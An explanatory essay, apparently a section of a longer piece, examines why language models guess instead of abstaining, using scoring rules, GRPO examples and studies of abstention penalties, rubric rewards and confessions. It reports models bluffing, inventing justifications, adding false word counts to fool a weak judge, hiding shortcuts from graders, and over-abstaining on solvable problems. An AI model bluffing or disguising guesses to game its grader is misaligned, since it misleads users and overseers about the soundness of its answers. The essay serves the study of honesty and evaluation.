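After both attempts to count the ways to cut the polygon fail, the model could abstain, meaning report that it has no answer. The usual scoring rule gives abstaining 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess of 42 earns full marks, so the model gains nothing by abstaining.

### When does a guess pay?

Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, and that a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

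*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

When a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, however unsure the test-taker is. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams.

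Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points. The expected score of a guess becomes *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, when *c* = 0.25, and 50% when *c* = 1. If the failed counts leave six possible values for the polygon problem, a random choice among them has a 17% chance of being right, so guessing raises the expected score when there is no penalty but not when *c* is 0.25 or 1. If three values are left, the chance is 33%, so guessing raises the expected score at *c* = 0.25 but not at *c* = 1.

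Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating them in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is the same formula solved for *c*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (although the paper prints 2), and 90% gives 9. Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

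Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

A penalty can change which model looks better. OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below apply the formula to those results.

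| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with *c* = 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.25 |
| Points with *c* = 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer, *c*, is less than about 0.04 points. At *c* = 1, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because each was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

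### How does training reinforce a guess?

A benchmark only measures a model, but training often uses the same scoring rule to change it. An outcome-based reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. As Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) explain in *Honesty Is a Race*, GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the average.

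Suppose a model attempts the polygon problem eight times, and every derivation fails. Two attempts end in a guess of 42, so the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25.

| How the attempt ends | Number | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore the answer is 42" | 2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| A wrong number | 4 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A report that both counts failed | 2 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training makes the first kind of attempt more likely and the other two less likely. The reward applies to the whole text, so it reinforces the failed counts and the unwarranted "therefore" along with the answer, 42. Training also discourages an honest report of failure exactly as much as a wrong guess.

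The result is the same if the model recalled 42 instead of guessing it. Mang and colleagues argue that outcome-based training reinforces such recall because it rewards a remembered answer as much as a derived one. Ren and colleagues similarly conjecture that guessing and checking is a rational policy under this reward, and they propose a controlled training experiment to test this.

If all eight attempts had ended in wrong numbers, every reward would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Mendi and Bent (2026) had this difficulty in *Why2Speak*, when they trained a small model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. When all the sampled attempts made the same choice, training gave no signal, even if that choice was wrong. A model that never abstains during training therefore can't learn that abstaining would bring a higher reward.

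Outcome-based reward is not the whole cause, because Arcuschin and colleagues also found illogical shortcuts in models trained without it. Those models had higher shortcut rates than the thinking models from the same developers, but they were also worse at the problems, so they probably had more failed derivations that a shortcut could hide.

The problem may begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Published solutions to mathematics problems also seldom end with the writer admitting failure, so imitation alone could teach a model to finish with an answer.

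Longer reasoning can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have abstained. In their experiment with reversed questions, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten attempts at each question. With a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, at least one attempt ended without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%. Some of the extra answers may have been well founded, but the researchers found cases where the model used the longer reasoning to invent grounds for a yes or a no.

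### Does it help to tell a model that it may abstain?

Stating a penalty in the prompt has had mixed results. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models hardly responded to one. In a later test by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always abstained.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes that test and reports a similar one on small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of short factual questions. An extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

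Ren and colleagues tested the same kind of offer on hard science and mathematics problems. Their neutral prompt asked for a final answer without mentioning abstention, and the models never abstained. They then wrote four instructions that discourage shortcuts and let the model answer "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY". They included this option because a model without it might hide its shortcuts instead of admitting failure.

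The strictest instruction has the model name its method first, carry out the derivation, and then label each key step as derived or guessed. If any key step was a guess, the model must abstain. On a difficult set of mathematics problems, it had these effects:

| Share of responses | Neutral prompt | Strictest instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.6% | 37.3% | −13.3 |
| Correct, without a shortcut | 41.2% | 35.2% | −6.0 |
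| Correct, with a shortcut | 9.4% | 2.1% | −7.3 |
| Wrong | 49.4% | 35.4% | −14.0 |
| Abstained | 0% | 27.3% | +27.3 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had depended on shortcuts, and 7.3 of the 13.3 lost points did. The other 6.0 points, or 45% of the loss, came from answers their judge rated sound. The judge misses many shortcuts, so the truly sound share could be smaller. The instruction removed 78% of the correct answers with shortcuts and 15% of those without.

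The instruction also reduced wrong answers by 14.0 points, so about half of the abstentions replaced errors. If we score only the final answers, it is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 13.3/14.0, or 0.95 points.

A milder instruction gave a much better trade-off. It tells the model that the grade depends on how it gets its answer, but permits an exhaustive search where the problem requires one. On a larger set of problems from mathematics, physics and chemistry, it lowered accuracy only from 41.5% to 39.8%. Correct answers without shortcuts rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.1%. The models abstained on 13.1% of the problems, and wrong answers fell from 58.5% to 47.1%. This instruction is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.15 points.

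Strict instructions also reduce sound correct answers more in some models than in others. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.2 reported failure on 33.6% of the problems in the larger set, yet its share of sound correct answers fell only from 19.6% to 18.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 reported failure less often, on 23.5%, but its share fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, apparently because it gave up on many problems that it could solve.

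### Can training reward abstention?

Developers can build the penalty into training instead of the prompt. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the case *c* = 1, so the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* varies the penalty and finds that this changes how cautious the trained model is. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model to adjust to whatever penalty it was given.

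A badly chosen reward can make a model abstain on almost every problem. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Alibaba model on school mathematics, giving it a reward of *r* for a correct answer and *b* for "I don't know". Answering earns more on average when *p* × *r* > *b*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. The model started with a success rate of about 70%, so if a correct answer earns 1 point, the break-even reward for abstaining is about 0.70. The model never collapsed into abstaining in runs where answering earned more. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, the model answered at most 20% of new problems by the end of training, although it could solve most of them.

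*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents such training failures as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy. Once every attempt in a group abstains, the equal rewards give GRPO no learning signal, which makes recovery difficult.

In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models for judging whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm, or answer "correct" for a smaller reward without any check. A model that bluffed by calling a buggy program "correct" therefore always received the smaller reward. Raising the reward for confirmed bugs discouraged bluffing, but only up to a point. At three times the break-even ratio, two models wrongly called about half of the correct programs buggy.

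In a version of the task with logic puzzles, learning to bluff changed what the model reported more than what it represented internally. A probe fitted before training could still read the correct verdict from the model's activations after its honesty had fallen sharply.

### Rewarding the steps

Mang and colleagues changed what earns a reward for a solution instead of adding one for abstention. They built their reward model in three stages:

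1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, or marking scheme, for each training problem. The rubrics target known flaws. To prevent miracle steps, for example, they require an explicit logical link between one step and the next. They accept any valid method, and the researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference.
2. Gemini used the rubrics to score a varied collection of solutions from 0 to 10.
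3. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to predict those scores from the problem, the rubric and the solution.

They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems. The first copy's reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The second copy's reward was the rubric score, which can give a failed attempt some credit for sound work.

| Flaw in solutions with correct answers | Outcome-based reward | Rubric reward |
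|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors rose, probably because the solutions were longer and left more room for small slips.

The paper's best-known result is a rise in verified success on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 62.6%. Verified success is the share of problems on which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and, according to Gemini, sound, so 62.6% is not the model's success rate on a typical attempt. On another 21.3% of the problems, down from 31.2% with outcome-based reward, some attempts reached the correct answer but none gave a sound solution.

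The method depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results. A model that had only learned to produce answers that Gemini scores highly would also have done well. This explanation is less likely because Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found close agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, so the benefit may come partly from having a strong teacher. The approach is also hard to extend to problems that the teacher cannot solve.

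### Asking for a confession afterwards

A model could also guess in its answer and admit it in a separate report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the model answers, it receives another message requesting the report. The model then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. The report doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

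In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model writes that exact counts are hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence of the letter, as if it had counted the words. In its confession, the model reports that it did not meet the requirement.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations, so it depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. Most missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake.

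*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But an honest one is easy to write and easy to check, because the model can point to what it did wrong. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they have a higher expected reward than false ones.

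This reasoning applies well to a terminal guess. A judge can verify "I guessed 42" by seeing that both counts failed, whereas verifying "42 follows from my working" requires checking a derivation. But the model must first recognise that it guessed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually identify its own illogical steps when asked in a separate conversation, which is encouraging, but a model that mistakes a vague memory for an established fact would not confess to guessing. OpenAI's tests covered violated instructions, cheating and invented facts, so they do not show how well the method works on failed derivations.

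A LessWrong reply, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts that honesty is probably the easier course for current models but doubts that this will last. If a model confesses no problems, checking that confession can be as hard as checking the original answer. Confessions also don't remove the incentive to guess, and they help only if the user, or a program acting for the user, asks for them and reads them.

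### Can a better reward produce better-disguised guesses?

Training meant to reward good reasoning rewards whatever reasoning the judge accepts. If a model can guess and then write a justification that the judge accepts, training will reinforce that kind of justification.

Some of the drop in shortcuts under the strict instructions could reflect models hiding them better, because a judge can mistake a shortcut for a derivation. When Ren and colleagues examined where an early version of their judge disagreed with the experts, they found that it tended to assess whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had carried out the crucial steps. In chemistry, the judge accepted compounds recalled from memory when the checks that followed read like analysis. In physics, it accepted cited equations in place of the derivation that the problem required.

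Mang and colleagues' reward model has a similar weakness. Its scores were informative. Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those it scored 0 were unsound, compared with 17.6% of those it scored 10. But training rewards every solution that scores 10, including the unsound ones. The reward model also stays fixed while the model it trains keeps changing, so the trained model can learn to produce unsound solutions that the reward model misses.

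OpenAI deliberately produced this kind of failure in the letter-writing task by having a weaker model, which counted words badly, act as the judge. The trained model learned to add false word counts, and its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. These counts served the same purpose as a false claim to have checked an answer. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

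Mang and colleagues' results suggest that their model did not learn mainly to disguise unsound solutions. Longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass verification, so the model was not succeeding merely by writing more. But they trained for only 200 steps, and a longer run would give the model more chances to exploit the reward. To detect that, experts would need to read the solutions the reward model scored highest and check whether the share of unsound ones rose as training continued.

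Even a perfect judge of validity would not guarantee faithful reasoning. If a model recalled the answer 42 and wrote out a correct sum instead of two failed counts, the judge would reward it for text that justifies the answer but misrepresents how the model got it.
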